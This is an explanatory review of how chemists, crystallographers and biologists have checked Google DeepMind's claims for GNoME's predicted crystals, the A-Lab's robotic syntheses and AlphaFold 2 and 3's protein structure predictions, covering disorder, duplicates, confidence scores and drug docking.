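# How scientists have judged the claims made for GNoME and AlphaFold

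## The systems and the claims made for them

GNoME and AlphaFold are artificial intelligence systems built by Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. GNoME, short for Graph Networks for Materials Exploration, proposes inorganic crystals and predicts which of them are stable. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and its 2024 version also predicts how other molecules attach to them. Google DeepMind has presented both as major scientific advances, and chemists, crystallographers and biologists have since checked its claims. Some of these checks cover the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, whose first results appeared in *Nature* on the same day as GNoME's in November 2023.

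The answer also matters outside these fields, because some people say companies should build AI like AlphaFold instead of general-purpose systems. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, does not go that far, but *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) calls the system "the template for how AI can accelerate all of science".

### When a crystal counts as stable

Density functional theory (DFT) is an approximate quantum method for calculating a material's energy. The researcher supplies the elements and the position of every atom, usually for a perfect, endlessly repeating crystal at absolute zero. The resulting energy is useful mainly for checking whether the same atoms would have a lower energy if rearranged into other compounds.

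Table salt (sodium chloride) and potassium chloride, which shops sell as a salt substitute, make a simple case. Suppose a computer proposes a compound NaKCl₂, in which sodium and potassium alternate in a regular pattern. The test is to compare its energy with that of the two separate salts:

ΔE = E(NaKCl₂) − E(NaCl) − E(KCl)

If ΔE is negative, the compound is stable against splitting into the two salts, and if it is positive, splitting would lower the energy. More elements allow more competing compounds, so the comparison has to cover every combination of known compounds that adds up to the same composition. Materials scientists call the lowest-energy compounds for a given set of elements the convex hull. By calculation, a compound on the hull will not break down into others, while one above it should, though this can take practically forever. Diamond, for example, lies above the hull because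 graphite has lower energy, yet diamonds last. Each new low-energy compound lowers the hull and may leave older entries above it.

Real sodium and potassium chloride form no such patterned compound. When a chemist heats them together, they form a disordered crystal, in which the chloride ions keep their own positions while sodium and potassium share the rest at random. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions. Heat favours the random arrangement, and the two salts separate again if the crystal cools slowly. A calculation at absolute zero leaves out this effect of heat. It also needs a whole atom in every position, so it cannot handle one that is half sodium and half potassium. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explain in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that databases of calculated materials therefore list ordered structures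 even where the real material may be partly disordered. A database may thus hold a patterned compound with its own space group, or symmetry label, where a chemist would find a random mixture that was already known.

### GNoME's crystals

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts from existing crystals, many of them in the Materials Project, an open database of DFT-calculated materials. Software alters these crystals by swapping one element for another. Earlier researchers had worked out the odds of each swap from known compounds. The GNoME team changed the odds so that unusual swaps came up more often, and changed the software so that it could also replace just some of an element's atoms. At first the team required the electric charges in these partly altered compounds to balance, but it dropped the rule to get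 more candidates. The process generated more than a billion candidates in all.

No one could run DFT on a billion crystals, so a neural network screens them first. It treats each crystal as a graph, with atoms as points and links between near neighbours, and predicts its energy. The program discards candidates whose predicted energy is too far above the hull, then uses DFT to calculate the energies of the promising ones that remain. Those results become new training data, and the stable crystals become starting points for further swaps. The team repeated this cycle six times, and the network's typical error fell from 21 to 11 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. A second branch of the system starts from chemical formulas alone and tries 100 random structures for each promising formula.

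The technical claim concerns the hit rate, the share of the network's picks that DFT then finds to be stable relative to the Materials Project. It rose from below 6% to above 80% (33% for the branch that works from formulas), which saves a lot of computing time. The hit rate measures how well the network predicts DFT results and involves no laboratory work. Merchant and colleagues repeated some calculations with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% of the two- and three-element compounds were again found to be stable. This guards against errors specific to one approximation, but not against those that both forms share, such as leaving out disorder.

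GNoME's searches found 2.2 million structures below the earlier hull. Many of them compete with one another, and 381,000 new entries remained on the hull after the team redrew it. Together with older entries, these brought the number of stable crystals to 421,000, up from 48,000.

Merchant and colleagues compared GNoME's predictions with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimentally determined inorganic crystals. They had taken their starting crystals from 2021 database snapshots, and chemists elsewhere had made new compounds since then. Of the structures in the ICSD, 736 matched ones that GNoME had reached independently. These matches support the method, but they amount to only about 0.2% of the 381,000, and the chemists had chosen their compounds for their own reasons, so the matches can't be used to estimate a success rate for the rest. Merchant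 and Cubuk (2023) went further in the company's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, concluding that the matches show the predictions "accurately reflect reality".

The public claims went further still. The *Nature* paper describes the work as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity", though the increase is nearly ninefold and "known" means calculated. The announcement called the predicted compounds "technologically viable materials" and the 2.2 million crystals "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". Merchant and Cubuk don't explain the 800 years, but their figures suggest a derivation. They credit computational methods with 28,000 new materials over the previous decade, and at that pace 2.2 million would take about 790 years. If the figure was calculated this way, it compares GNoME's pace with that of earlier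 computational methods. It also includes structures that were no longer on the hull after it was redrawn; the 381,000 that remained would take about 136 years at the same pace.

Merchant and colleagues are more cautious near the end of the paper, where they list open problems: competition between different structures of the same compound, the effects of atomic vibration and of disorder, and "ultimately, synthesizability", meaning whether anyone can make the materials.

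### The A-Lab

The A-Lab's builders wanted to speed up that last step. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory that plans, runs and interprets its own experiments on inorganic powders. Models trained on published syntheses propose recipes. Robotic arms mix the ingredients, heat them in furnaces and grind the product. An instrument then records how the powder scatters X-rays, which gives a pattern characteristic of the crystals in it. Software compares this pattern with simulated ones to identify the compounds present and their amounts. If the target makes up half the sample or less, another algorithm suggests a new recipe.

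The team reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets over 17 days, but Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues cut the count to 36 in their 2026 *Author Correction*. The modest claim is that a robot can follow and improve recipes well enough to make most of the compounds a computer selects. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that the success rate demonstrates the effectiveness of AI-driven platforms "for autonomous materials discovery". Merchant and Cubuk cited the result in their announcement as a sign of what GNoME could lead to. The connection was loose, because the A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project and the team used Google DeepMind's data to cross-check their stability.

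### AlphaFold 2 and its blind test

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein's function depends largely on the shape its chain folds into. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, takes in a protein's amino acid sequence together with the sequences of related proteins, lined up position by position. The related sequences help predict the shape because two positions that tend to change together in evolution often touch in the folded chain. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for the pairs of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. Some of the updates work on amino acids three at a time, because the distances between three points in space must be consistent with one another. A final module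 converts the tables into coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, and the network runs its output through again to refine it. The system learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures.

AlphaFold 2 became famous through CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. No team can look up the answers or train on them, and independent scientists score the predictions. Their main measure is the global distance test (GDT). *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* defines it as the average of the percentages of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions when the prediction is laid over the experimental structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A random model scores roughly 20. Scores around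 90 are informally considered competitive with experiment, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), which announced the result.

AlphaFold 2's median score in the 2020 round was 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest class of targets. Jumper and colleagues also report a median error in the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) puts about two thirds of the predictions above 90, where the remaining differences are no larger than one would expect from experimental error. Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, called the problem "largely solved for single proteins". He specified single proteins because the targets were single proteins or parts of them, and the organisers named complexes of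 several proteins as the next frontier. That judgement has held. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores for single proteins had almost stopped rising in the 2024 round, probably because most predictions already agree with experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows.

Users outside the contest usually have no experimental structure to compare with, so AlphaFold gives each part of a prediction a confidence score called pLDDT. The score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the distances between neighbouring atoms would match an experiment. Colour-coded pictures of predictions commonly divide the scale at 50, 70 and 90. When Jumper and colleagues compared the score with the true accuracy of 10,795 protein chains, the correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT is a good guide on average,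 but parts with high scores can still be wrong. Because the score is local, two halves of a protein can each have a high pLDDT even when their position relative to each other is wrong. AlphaFold gives a separate estimate of confidence in that relative position.

Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a public database of predicted protein structures in 2021. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that experimentally determined structures then covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. A year later the database grew from nearly one million structures to over 200 million. In 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper, the AlphaFold 2 paper's first author, received a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

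The claims made for AlphaFold grew as its database did. Jumper and colleagues had claimed "near experimental accuracy in a majority of cases", and only for one component of the protein folding problem, the prediction of the final shape. The title of the 2020 announcement called AlphaFold a solution to "a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". In *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe*, Hassabis (2022) wrote that the system could predict a protein's shape "down to atomic accuracy, at scale and in minutes". By 2025 Hassabis and colleagues were writing that AlphaFold 2 had "solved the protein structure prediction problem", and that experimenters would have needed hundreds of millions of years to match the database. That comparison treats every prediction as equal to an experimental structure, whatever its pLDDT.

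### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 takes as input the sequences of proteins, DNA or RNA, any chemical modifications to them, and small molecules written as a line of text. It predicts a single structure showing how these molecules fit together, with confidence scores. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the last stage of AlphaFold 2's network with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. During training, the model learns to restore real structures after random noise has been added to their atoms' positions. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. Different random starts can give different structures, so the standard procedure is to generate 25 and keep the one with the highest confidence.

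The predictions that matter for drug research involve ligands, small molecules that bind to proteins. Abramson and colleagues tested the model on a benchmark of 428 protein–ligand structures, counting a prediction as correct if the ligand's atoms lay within 2 ångströms of their true positions on average. To keep the test fair, they trained a separate version on older data only. This version clearly beat Vina, a standard docking program, even though Vina received the solved shape of the protein.

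According to the AlphaFold 3 paper, the model covers "nearly all molecular types present in the Protein Data Bank". Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024), broadened this to all of life's molecules. It also claimed "unprecedented accuracy" and an improvement of at least 50% over existing methods for interactions between proteins and other types of molecule. The company hoped the model would transform drug discovery, but waited six months to release the code and weights for academic use.

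Abramson and colleagues describe several of the model's failures. It predicts static structures like those in the PDB, while real proteins move. In one of their examples, the model always predicted a closed structure, with or without the ligand, although the protein is open when nothing is bound to it. The diffusion step can also produce plausible structure in stretches of protein that have none, though usually with very low confidence. On the ligand benchmark, 4.4% of predictions contained a molecule, or part of one, in mirror image, an error that can determine whether a drug works.

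The phrase "all of life's molecules" overstates AlphaFold 3's abilities more for some molecules than for others. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that in CASP's 2024 round, AlphaFold 3 placed drug-like ligands more accurately than any competing team. For RNA, it scored below the best team, and almost every prediction from any method was poor unless a related structure was already available.

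## Chemists' checks of GNoME's crystals and the A-Lab's products

### Reading GNoME's list by hand

Google DeepMind released the compositions and structures of GNoME's stable crystals, so chemists could look through them. Cheetham and Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, assessed them in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They held that a predicted compound should be credible, meaning that someone could make it; novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of known compounds; and supported by some evidence that it is useful. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three standards.

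They began with the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, an archive within the Materials Project that gives fuller details of some of the crystals. Because they were looking for faults and did not choose these entries at random, their findings show what kinds of fault occur but not how often. They then picked 10 compounds at random from the full released list, which had 384,870 entries, slightly more than the 381,000 in the *Nature* paper.

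They repeatedly found false order, in which elements that would normally mix at random in a crystal are assigned separate positions. The lanthanides, a row of metals near the bottom of the periodic table, are so alike that they normally mix this way. GNoME's list nevertheless includes TbSmSeO₂, in which terbium and samarium have separate positions, although their ions carry the same charge and have similar radii, 0.92 and 0.96 ångströms. If the two metals mix, the compound has the same structure as La₂SeO₂, which a chemist described in 1960.

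One of the 10 random picks shows how much this can change the look of a formula. Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ seems to be an unfamiliar compound of five elements. But hafnium and zirconium are two of the most similar elements in the periodic table, and niobium is likely to share positions with them in a compound so rich in metal. Write M for any of the three. The formula has 4 atoms of hafnium, 1 of niobium and 11 of zirconium, or 16 M in all, so it becomes

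M₁₆Ir₈N₄ = 4 × M₄Ir₂N

One of GNoME's predicted crystals, which contains hafnium, zirconium and niobium, resembles Zr₄Ir₂N, a compound in the chemical literature since the 1960s. The angles of the predicted crystal's repeating unit are 59.7°, and at exactly 60° the unit would describe a cubic crystal like Zr₄Ir₂N. The prediction is new only if the hafnium, zirconium and niobium atoms occupy separate positions, which Cheetham and Seshadri think is unlikely.

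They found a relative in the ICSD for all 10, usually with higher symmetry than GNoME's version. Ten is a small sample. Even if only three quarters of the list had such relatives, all 10 compounds in a sample would have one about one time in eighteen. A compound with a known relative can also still be new. Inorganic chemists rarely find an entirely new type of structure, and most new compounds are new combinations of elements in a known type.

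The symmetry of the whole list gives broader evidence of false order. A crystal has a centre of symmetry if every atom has an identical partner directly opposite it across a central point. Only one of the 24 most common space groups in the ICSD lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of structures. The four most common space groups in GNoME's list all lack one, and together they account for about a third of the entries. False order would have this effect, because giving two similar metals separate positions often puts different elements on opposite sides of the centre. Cooling could also have this effect, since some real crystals lose symmetry as they cool and DFT describes them at absolute zero, but Cheetham and Seshadri saw no evidence of this in the entries they examined.

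The calculations for GNoME's radioactive compounds may be correct, but few people could ever use these compounds. The list has 18,138 compounds of scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, actinium and protactinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, and the known actinium compounds have the same structures as those of lanthanum, which is stable and much easier to get. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which brings the radioactive share of the list to about 11%. The A-Lab's builders left out all six elements when they chose their own targets.

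A few entries look chemically wrong. TbSmF₃₀ has far more fluorine than its two metals can bind, and the predicted structure holds the excess as fluorine molecules, some of which link the metal atoms. Cheetham and Seshadri know of no fluoride like it. They suspect that DFT has trouble comparing the energy of a crystal with that of a gas. The *Nature* paper's few examples of useful materials were solids that conduct lithium ions, which battery makers want. Many contain elements such as tellurium or iodine. Such materials let lithium through but usually break down too easily in a battery.

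Cheetham and Seshadri called the work an exciting advance. They found the overall compositions credible and said this gave them confidence that the underlying approach was sound. Among the borides, for instance, GNoME had proposed ratios of metal to boron that chemists know well. They were also impressed that it found a new composition, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, for a well-known family of alloys. They expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, though they had yet to find one. But they considered GNoME's output "a list of proposed compounds" and so rejected the claim that it had expanded the number of known materials tenfold.

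### Counting duplicates

Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, used software to look for duplicates among the 384,870 entries. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials space* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2025) describes the method. For each atom, the software lists the distances to its 100 nearest neighbours and subtracts the distances one would expect from the crystal's density alone. Together, these lists form a fingerprint that stays the same however one chooses the crystal's repeating unit. To compare two crystals, the software matches their lists as closely as it can and measures the remaining difference. If someone disguises a crystal by moving every atom slightly, the fingerprint changes by at most twice the largest move. The comparison ignores which elements the atoms are, so it also catches copies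 in which someone has swapped an element. According to *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026), a desktop computer can fingerprint 170,513 ICSD structures in about 35 minutes.

The published counts of exact duplicates seem to disagree. Chemical & Engineering News (2025), in *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, reported that Kurlin's group had found 1,224 identical pairs in GNoME's list, along with 43 triplets and one quadruplet. A poster by the group, Widdowson and Kurlin's *Ultra-fast detection of (near-)duplicate structures across major crystal databases*, gives 1,089 pairs, 43 triples and one set of four. The likely explanation is that the larger figure includes the pairs inside the bigger sets. A triple contains 3 pairs and a set of four contains 6, and

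1,089 + (43 × 3) + 6 = 1,224

On that reading, the list has 1,178 surplus entries, or about 0.3% of the total. Removing them would hardly change the number of crystals, but their presence raises a question about how the team produced the crystals. Daniel Widdowson, Kurlin's co-author, told the magazine that after GNoME swaps an element, the simulation should move the atoms, so one would expect near-duplicates but not exact ones. The magazine also reported calls to retract the *Nature* paper.

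Near-duplicates are far more common. Chemical & Engineering News reported Kurlin's estimate that more than 10% of GNoME's stable crystals may be near-duplicates of existing ones, often with an atom or two replaced. GNoME did not invent the structure of such a crystal, but the compound may still be new, depending on which elements changed and whether chemists had already made that combination. Sodium chloride and silver chloride, for example, are different compounds with the same arrangement of atoms, and their neighbouring atoms are 2.82 and 2.77 ångströms apart, respectively.

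Kurlin had also criticised the Cambridge Structural Database, a collection of measured organic and metal–organic crystals. Its staff asked in IUCr's *Duplicate dilemma* (2026) whether duplicates are necessarily a bad thing. Duplicates need not be bad in an experimental database, because a second measurement can confirm the first, but a second copy of a calculated crystal confirms nothing and inflates the count of discoveries. In a reply also titled *Duplicate dilemma*, Kurlin objected that the staff had used the term "crystal structure" more than ten times without defining it.

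### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab's claims could be checked more firmly because it had produced real powders. Szymanski and colleagues drew its targets from the Materials Project, though critics, including Widdowson and Kurlin, sometimes call them GNoME crystals. The team started with entries that the database marked as theoretical and calculated to be on or very near the convex hull. They removed compositions that appeared in a handbook of inorganic compounds or in syntheses that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Of the remaining 432 candidates, 146 should survive in air, and the team chose those whose ingredients were easy to get. Amil Merchant and Ekin Dogus Cubuk of Google DeepMind, who also co-wrote the A-Lab paper, supplied a cross-check from the company's stability data. The A-Lab therefore tested the Materials Project's predictions, and its results are relevant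 to GNoME only indirectly, in that both sets of predictions leave out disorder.

Judging whether a product was new depended on reading its X-ray powder pattern correctly. The pattern is a row of peaks. Their positions depend mainly on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights on which atoms sit where. If two metals that share positions become ordered, so that each takes its own, the repeating unit usually grows or loses symmetry, and extra peaks may appear. But X-rays scatter from electrons, so elements with nearly the same number of electrons, such as tin (50) and antimony (51), scatter X-rays almost equally. Swapping the two barely changes the pattern, and the extra peaks from ordering can be too faint to see.

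Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found this problem in one of the A-Lab's products, an oxide of lead, tin and antimony. The calculated patterns for the predicted ordered compound and a known disordered one were almost identical, so a good match with the predicted compound gave no reason to think that the A-Lab had made anything new. The chemists could explain the measured pattern with the known compound plus some tin oxide.

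In other cases the diffraction pattern could show whether the A-Lab had made the predicted compound. The database predicted an ordered Mg₃NiO₄, which should give a peak at about 21.1°. The measured pattern had no such peak and fitted a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists had studied for years. For an oxide of magnesium, copper and vanadium, the peak that would have identified the compound was expected at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10° and could not have detected it.

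Leeman and colleagues examined all 43 products, including two that the A-Lab team had obtained with human help. The A-Lab had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the powder. In 24 of these 36, Leeman and colleagues found no evidence for the predicted ordering of atoms and judged that the product was probably a known disordered compound. In 18, including some of those 24, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern too poorly to prove anything. Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had correctly made three of its targets, but concluded that it had discovered no new materials, because other chemists had already reported all three. They had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published plots, and they did not present their own fits as definitive.

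Widdowson and Kurlin later found that chemists had made eight of the 43 compounds between 1964 and 2011. One of the eight was an oxide that Leeman and colleagues had traced back only to 2022. The A-Lab had picked its targets from the Materials Project, so one would expect to find them there. Widdowson and Kurlin found 42 of the 43 in that database, but they took this as a sign that GNoME had repeated its training data.

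Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, conceded that its analysis fell short of human standards. According to Leeman and colleagues, his group still maintained that the A-Lab could quickly show that a compound can be made, leaving chemists to improve the recipe and study the product. Leeman and colleagues rejected this claim because they thought that, in at least 40 of the 43 cases, the data could equally mean that the A-Lab had not made the predicted compound.

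In a 2026 correction in *Nature*, Szymanski and colleagues withdrew the claim of novelty but kept most of the claim of synthesis. They wrote that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the title and changed the abstract to describe the work as autonomous materials synthesis instead of discovery. They removed one of the 41 reported successes because it had been in the training data. They then checked the remaining 40 patterns by hand, confirming 36 and calling 4 inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this analysis. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

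Szymanski and colleagues count 36 compounds and Leeman and colleagues count three, partly because they define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues accept a disordered version of a target if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure, arguing that the database can list only ordered compounds. Leeman and colleagues reply that order can change a compound's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, so a prediction of the ordered compound is wrong if only the disordered one forms. Both positions make sense, but the first is enough only if the aim is to show that a robot can make a powder of a given composition, while a claim of discovery has to meet the second.

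The new analysis answers the complaint about poor fits more directly. For each of the 36, the team reports that it compared the pattern with known compounds and could fit it well only by including the target. Leeman and colleagues had said this comparison was missing. The analysis still relies on the original X-ray patterns, without the separate measurements of chemical composition that they had also recommended.

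Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between a target's calculated stability and whether the A-Lab could make it, at least among compounds on or near the hull. They traced three of the lab's 17 failures to probable errors in the calculations. In one case, a poor setting in the Materials Project made a common ytterbium oxide look less stable than it is, which probably made the target, YbMoO₄, look stable when it wasn't. Such errors matter for GNoME because its list also depends on comparing compounds' calculated energies.

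A problem with disorder arose again in 2025, when Microsoft presented MatterGen, a model that generates crystals, and reported that a laboratory had made TaCr₂O₆, a crystal the model had designed. The X-ray data turned out to fit a disordered compound that chemists already knew.

### Compounds made without GNoME's help

In response to the criticism that GNoME repeated known compounds, Merchant, Cubuk and their co-authors count compounds that chemists have reported since the model's 2021 data snapshots as successes, according to Leeman and colleagues. Leeman and colleagues agree that this is fair. If a compound was not in the model's data, predicting it is still a success, even if a chemist publishes it first.

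The 736 matches between GNoME's structures and the ICSD show that some of the predictions describe real compounds, which fits Cheetham and Seshadri's view that the approach is sound. The matches don't show that the compounds are useful, since a database entry records only a structure. They also don't show that GNoME led anyone to make a compound, since the chemists worked independently of GNoME.

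Chemists can't calculate a success rate from the matches. To measure one, they would have to pick compounds at random from the list, try to make them, check each product for disorder and publish the failures along with the successes.

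## AlphaFold 2 tested against experiment and in use

### Predictions against X-ray data

CASP scored AlphaFold 2 against experimental structures, which are partly interpretations. X-ray data yield a map of where the electrons in a crystal are, and a crystallographer fits a model of the protein into that map. The fit is uncertain where the map is blurred, so CASP's organisers suggested that AlphaFold might sometimes be right where it disagreed with the PDB. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* by comparing predictions with the maps themselves.

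One team recalculated electron density maps from the original X-ray data without using the models that crystallographers had deposited in the PDB, and kept the 102 best maps. The team's software started from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias left in the maps should favour AlphaFold. The team then measured how well each model matched its map, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The deposited models averaged 0.86 and the predictions 0.56. Some predictions had the right local shape but were slightly bent, or had two parts at the wrong angle. Correcting for this raised the predictions' average only to 0.67, so where a prediction and a deposited model disagreed, the deposited model was usually better.

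A protein's shape varies a little from one crystal to another, so Terwilliger and colleagues also compared pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. The errors below are distances between matching carbon atoms in the protein's backbone.

| Comparison | Median difference | Share differing by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
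| Prediction, pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Prediction, pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Prediction, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Even in the parts where AlphaFold was most confident, one amino acid in ten was badly out of place, twice the share found when comparing two crystal structures of the same protein. The team also checked the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone and do much of a protein's chemistry. In the parts with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7% clearly contradicted the map. Of the 733 amino acids that the original papers had discussed by name, which are the ones that matter most to biologists, 53 (also 7%) contradicted the map.

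Terwilliger and colleagues call the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses". A prediction is specific enough to suggest how a protein works and which experiment would test that idea. But AlphaFold 2 does not account for ligands, metal ions, chemical modifications or the protein's surroundings, so only experiments can settle details that depend on them. How much an error matters depends on the use. An error of 1 Å hardly affects a comparison of distantly related proteins, but it can spoil attempts to fit a drug into a protein's binding pocket.

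The 102 proteins were easier than average for AlphaFold. 86% of their amino acids had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. But many of the low-scoring stretches in human proteins probably have no fixed shape, and experiments would often fail to show one too.

### Proteins with more than one shape

AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one shape for each protein, but some proteins have two very different shapes. In a fold-switching protein, part of the chain refolds, for example from helices (coils) into a flat sheet, and the protein's function changes with it. Lee and Porter (2026) estimate in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds.

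In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold 2 on 92 fold-switching proteins, which can take two different shapes. Both shapes of each protein were already in the PDB and probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. The team counted a success only if the predicted structures for a protein included both shapes. With standard settings, AlphaFold 2 succeeded for 11 of the 92. To try to bring out the second shape, the team then used a version built for protein complexes and two methods that alter the related sequences AlphaFold receives. Across more than 280,000 predicted structures, all these approaches combined succeeded for about a third of the proteins.

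AlphaFold's confidence scores did not help pick out the right models. About 30% of all models from the most successful method matched neither known shape, but nearly 70% of the top-ranked models matched neither.

Chakravarty and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on seven proteins whose second shape was not in its training data, and it predicted both shapes for only one. The sample was small, and five of the seven were relatives of a single bacterial protein, RfaH. For one of the other two, nobody has shown that it switches folds.

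The team's clearest sign that AlphaFold had memorised some structures came from RfaH. One end of this protein is a bundle of helices when the protein is inactive and a sheet when it is active. On its own, that end folds into a sheet. The team gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence of that end alone, without the related sequences it uses as evolutionary evidence, and got helices in all 25 predicted structures. If AlphaFold had learned the physics, it should have predicted a sheet. The helices most likely came from the structure of the whole protein in the training data.

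Not everyone accepts this explanation. *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* (Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the two methods that Chakravarty and colleagues tested. The method sorts related sequences into groups and runs AlphaFold on each, on the theory that different groups carry evolutionary evidence for different shapes. Lee and Porter tested the theory with CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers had retrained without the alternative shapes. They gave it 12 groups of sequences that Wayment-Steele and colleagues had said contained such evidence, and none of the 1,200 resulting models matched an experimental structure. This is strong evidence that AlphaFold needs the second shape in its training data, but Porter is on one side of the dispute, as an author of the 2024 study. CFold did predict 57% of the alternative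 shapes left out of its training, mostly ones that involve small or moderate movements. The network can therefore generalise to proteins that bend or close, but nobody has shown that it can do so for proteins that refold.

*Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association* (Lee, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) describes the best later method, which relies on what AlphaFold 2 memorized in training. The method gives AlphaFold 2 a few related sequences chosen at random, sometimes only three, which is too few to infer a shape from evolution. This one method found both shapes for 32 of the 92 proteins, using 89% fewer models than the earlier methods. It also succeeded for 95% of 37 proteins with smaller movements. But for Sa1, one of the seven proteins in the harder test, it found the second shape only after the team added sequences of proteins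 already known to have that shape.

### Single mutations

Many genetic diseases come from a mutation that swaps one amino acid for another. In 2022, Buel and Walters tested whether AlphaFold 2 could predict how such a mutation changes a protein's shape. According to *GTExome*, they chose three proteins in which a mutation is known to disrupt the packing of the backbone. AlphaFold's predictions did not show the disruption.

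*Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models* argues that this expectation was wrong, because many mutations make the folded shape less stable without changing it. If a protein's folded state is 3 kilocalories per mole lower in energy than its unfolded state, more than 99% of the molecules are folded at room temperature. A mutation that destabilizes the folded state by 4 kilocalories per mole leaves only about 16% folded, although those molecules may have the same shape as before. AlphaFold predicts the folded shape but not how many molecules adopt it.

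The reply defends AlphaFold's predicted structure, but it also means that a doctor cannot judge from that structure alone whether a mutation is harmful. Other programs can estimate this from a structure. In *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications*, Akdel and colleagues (2022) ran three such programs on AlphaFold 2 models and on experimental structures, and compared the results with laboratory measurements of 117,135 mutations in 33 proteins. The results from AlphaFold models consistently matched the measurements as well as those from experimental structures, or better.

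### Finding where a drug binds

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. Docking software takes the protein's shape and searches for the position in which the drug fits best. In *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?*, Karelina, Noh and Dror (2023) tested whether AlphaFold 2's predicted shapes are good enough for docking. They used 18 G-protein-coupled receptors, a family of proteins targeted by about 35% of approved drugs in the United States. AlphaFold's training data ended in April 2018, before anyone had published a structure of any of the 18.

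The software placed 15% of ligands correctly (within 2 Å) when it used AlphaFold models. It placed 9% correctly with older models, which researchers had built by copying the structures of related proteins, but the difference could be due to chance. It placed 44% correctly with experimental structures of the same protein bound to a different ligand. A second docking program gave the same pattern.

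This was surprising because AlphaFold's pockets were much more accurate than those of the older models, with a median error of 1.3 Å against 3.3 Å. Part of the explanation may be that the error is an average over all the atoms in the pocket. Suppose a pocket has 100 atoms, and 96 are exactly right while 4 are out of place by 5 Å. The usual measure, the root mean square, gives

√(4 × 5² ÷ 100) = 1 Å

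The drug will not fit if the four atoms stick into the space where it should go, even though the score looks good. The experimental structures also had an advantage, since another ligand had already shaped the pocket. The experimental structures still did better when Karelina and colleagues left out cases in which the two ligands were similar.

Drug researchers do not always need to know a molecule's exact position in the receptor, because a model that often gets the details of binding wrong can still be good enough to find some molecules that bind. In 2024, *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1* reported using an AlphaFold model to find molecules that activate a receptor from this same family. AlphaFold 3 does not need a separate docking step.

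### Whether AlphaFold solved protein folding

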